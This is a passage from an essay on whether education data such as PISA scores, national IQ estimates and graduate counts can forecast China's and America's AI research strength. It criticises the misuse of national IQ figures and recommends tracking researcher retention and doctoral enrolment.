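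Journals are responding slowly. Sear has listed 174 studies that use the data and written to 18 journals, but only two have retracted a paper. One retracted paper was a 2010 article that linked national IQ to infectious disease, as Retraction Watch's *Do some IQ data need a 'public health warning?'* (2024) reported. In another journal, Gaygısız and Lajunen accepted in *Editorial note to* (2023) that the IQ analysis in their article on corruption was no longer valid.

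Proponents reply that scores from international school tests show a similar pattern and correlate strongly with wealth, health and innovation. *Survey of Expert Opinion on Intelligence* (Rindermann, Becker and Coyle, 2016) converts such scores to IQ by treating 500 points as an IQ of 100 and every 100 points above or below that as 15 IQ points. Yemeni fourth-graders' score of 209 on a 2011 mathematics and science test converts to an IQ of 56 (100 − 291 × 0.15), and South Koreans' score of 587 converts to 113.

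The arithmetic is correct, but changing the scale does not turn a school test into a measure of innate ability. With a mean of 56 and a standard deviation of 15, more than 80% of Yemenis would fall below 70, the usual threshold for intellectual disability. That is absurd as a description of people who run farms, shops and families, though such low test scores are believable for children in a very poor country with very poor schools. Rindermann and colleagues also express the gap as 11 years of schooling.

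The figures also change too much to measure a fixed national trait. The demographer Lyman Stone found that the database's estimates for successive generations rose from 97 to 123 in Singapore and from 105 to 114 in Hong Kong. He found that China's rose in the 1970s and then fell, though Chinese science grew enormously in the following decades. Either the estimates contain huge errors or national averages change a great deal within a lifetime. A fixed trait also could not explain a 14-point rise in China's share of researchers in three years.

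### Four errors of inference

People who forecast AI from schooling often look at average scores, as if average students built the models. The earlier count of top performers shows that a large population can outweigh a low average, and a wider spread of scores can too. Suppose country A's average is 0.2 standard deviations below country B's, but its scores are spread 10% more widely. About one person in 30,000 in B scores at least four standard deviations above B's average, and A has twice as many such people per head. According to the Chinese journal article, most of DeepSeek's core staff came from special science classes in selective schools, so their success is evidence about how China picks and trains its strongest pupils, but is little evidence about its ordinary classrooms.

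Another error is to apply a group average to an individual. Japan's mean mathematics score in PISA 2025 was 62 points above America's, a very large gap between countries. But scores within each country have a standard deviation of about 100 points, so a randomly chosen American would outscore a randomly chosen Japanese student about one time in three. A laboratory can read a candidate's papers and code, and their country's average score adds almost no further information. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said that people underestimated China's best researchers because too little ambitious research went on there for them to be noticed.

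Migration weakens the link between a country's schools and its laboratories. About two-thirds of the elite AI researchers in the United States earned their first degree abroad. Ilya Sutskever was born in Russia, went to school in Israel, earned his degrees in Canada and co-founded OpenAI in California, so no one could have predicted his work from American test scores. The link is stronger in China, where nearly all elite AI researchers earned their first degree there.

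The most common error is misjudging the timing. Students who took PISA in 2025 at 15 will leave school in about 2028 and finish a first degree by 2032, and those who do a doctorate will finish in about 2037. Some will join laboratories without a doctorate, but hardly any before 2032.

The 2025 test scores of American and Chinese students cannot explain the AI models of 2026. Researchers now aged 26 to 35 were 15, the age tested, between 2006 and 2015, so the relevant scores are from those years. American students averaged 487 in mathematics in 2009, 24 points higher than in 2025. China has very little data from that period, and no mainland jurisdiction had published results before Shanghai did in 2009. The combined score of Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Guangdong was 531 in 2015. In 2018, after Zhejiang replaced Guangdong, the group's score was 591. The 60-point rise is equivalent to three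 extra years of mathematics, which students cannot have learned in that time, so much of it probably came from the change of province.

Whether the 2025 scores will matter later depends partly on how fast AI advances. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless a deliberate slowdown prevented it. Even if it arrives nine years later than that, it will come before most of the students tested in 2025 would finish a doctorate. If human researchers are still essential in the 2040s, today's schools will matter a great deal to frontier research.

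School results also take time to affect the wider workforce. By 2037, people who were 15 or younger in 2025 will be at most 27 and will make up about 18% of those aged 20 to 64. Training adults would therefore do more for the use of AI in the next decade than any school reform.

### Where education did predict the result

Education data did give a useful warning about China years in advance. Chinese universities had 3.4 million students in 1998, against 14.5 million in the United States. By 2012 they had 23.9 million, about four million more than American colleges, according to the Harvard Business Review article. The number of engineers in China grew about 6% a year, from 5.2 million in 2000 to 17.7 million in 2020, according to government figures reported by Taipei Times (2025).

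The number of researchers rose after the expansion. China became the largest producer of science and engineering doctorates, according to Brookings, and Chinese universities supplied 29% of NeurIPS authors in 2019 and more than half in 2025. A student who entered university in 2005, during the expansion, would have finished a doctorate around 2014, so the timing is consistent with the expansion having caused the rise. Chinese universities have also added more than 2,300 undergraduate AI programs since 2018, according to the New York Times, but the first of their students to earn doctorates will finish only around 2027, so these programs cannot explain DeepSeek.

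The expansion was probably necessary for China's rise, but not sufficient. India trains large numbers of graduates but loses many of the best. Loyalka's work shows that a country can add graduates faster than it improves their skills. Damien Ma, who has run the main count of AI researchers, says that not every Chinese AI program produces top talent.

### What a forecaster can use

Counts of graduates and researchers are useful for forecasting because anyone can check them, they change from year to year, and those changes affect the supply of researchers after a known delay. A belief such as "Chinese schools kill creativity" has none of these advantages. Its supporters rarely say what result would prove them wrong, and a trait that supposedly lasts for centuries cannot help predict a change within five years.

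| Indicator | What it can help forecast | Useful horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Retention of researchers, and arrivals from abroad | Who will be available to a country's laboratories | 1–5 years |
| Doctoral enrolment and papers from top universities | Supply of new specialists | 2–6 years |
| First-degree enrolment in computing and mathematics | Size of the pool for doctoral programs | 5–10 years |
| Number of top performers at age 15 | Rough limit on future specialists | 12–20 years |
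| Average school scores | Skills of the whole workforce, and perhaps the use of AI | 10–40 years |
| Cultural generalizations about schooling | Nothing reliable | None |

The horizons are rough estimates based on the length of each stage of education. Retention deserves the most weight in a forecast for the next few years because it changes quickly. It depends on jobs, pay and visas, which governments can change within months. China's retention rate rose by 12 points in three years, too short a time for any school reform to have had an effect.

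Politics can also move people out of a field within months. In 2020 the Chinese government began cracking down on its large technology companies. Layoffs followed, and record numbers of young people competed for stable but poorly paid civil service jobs. The government's support for AI partly shielded that field, according to Yanbo Wang, who studies Chinese entrepreneurship at the University of Hong Kong. Wang expects China's long-term strength in AI to depend on both science education and how the state treats private investors and companies.
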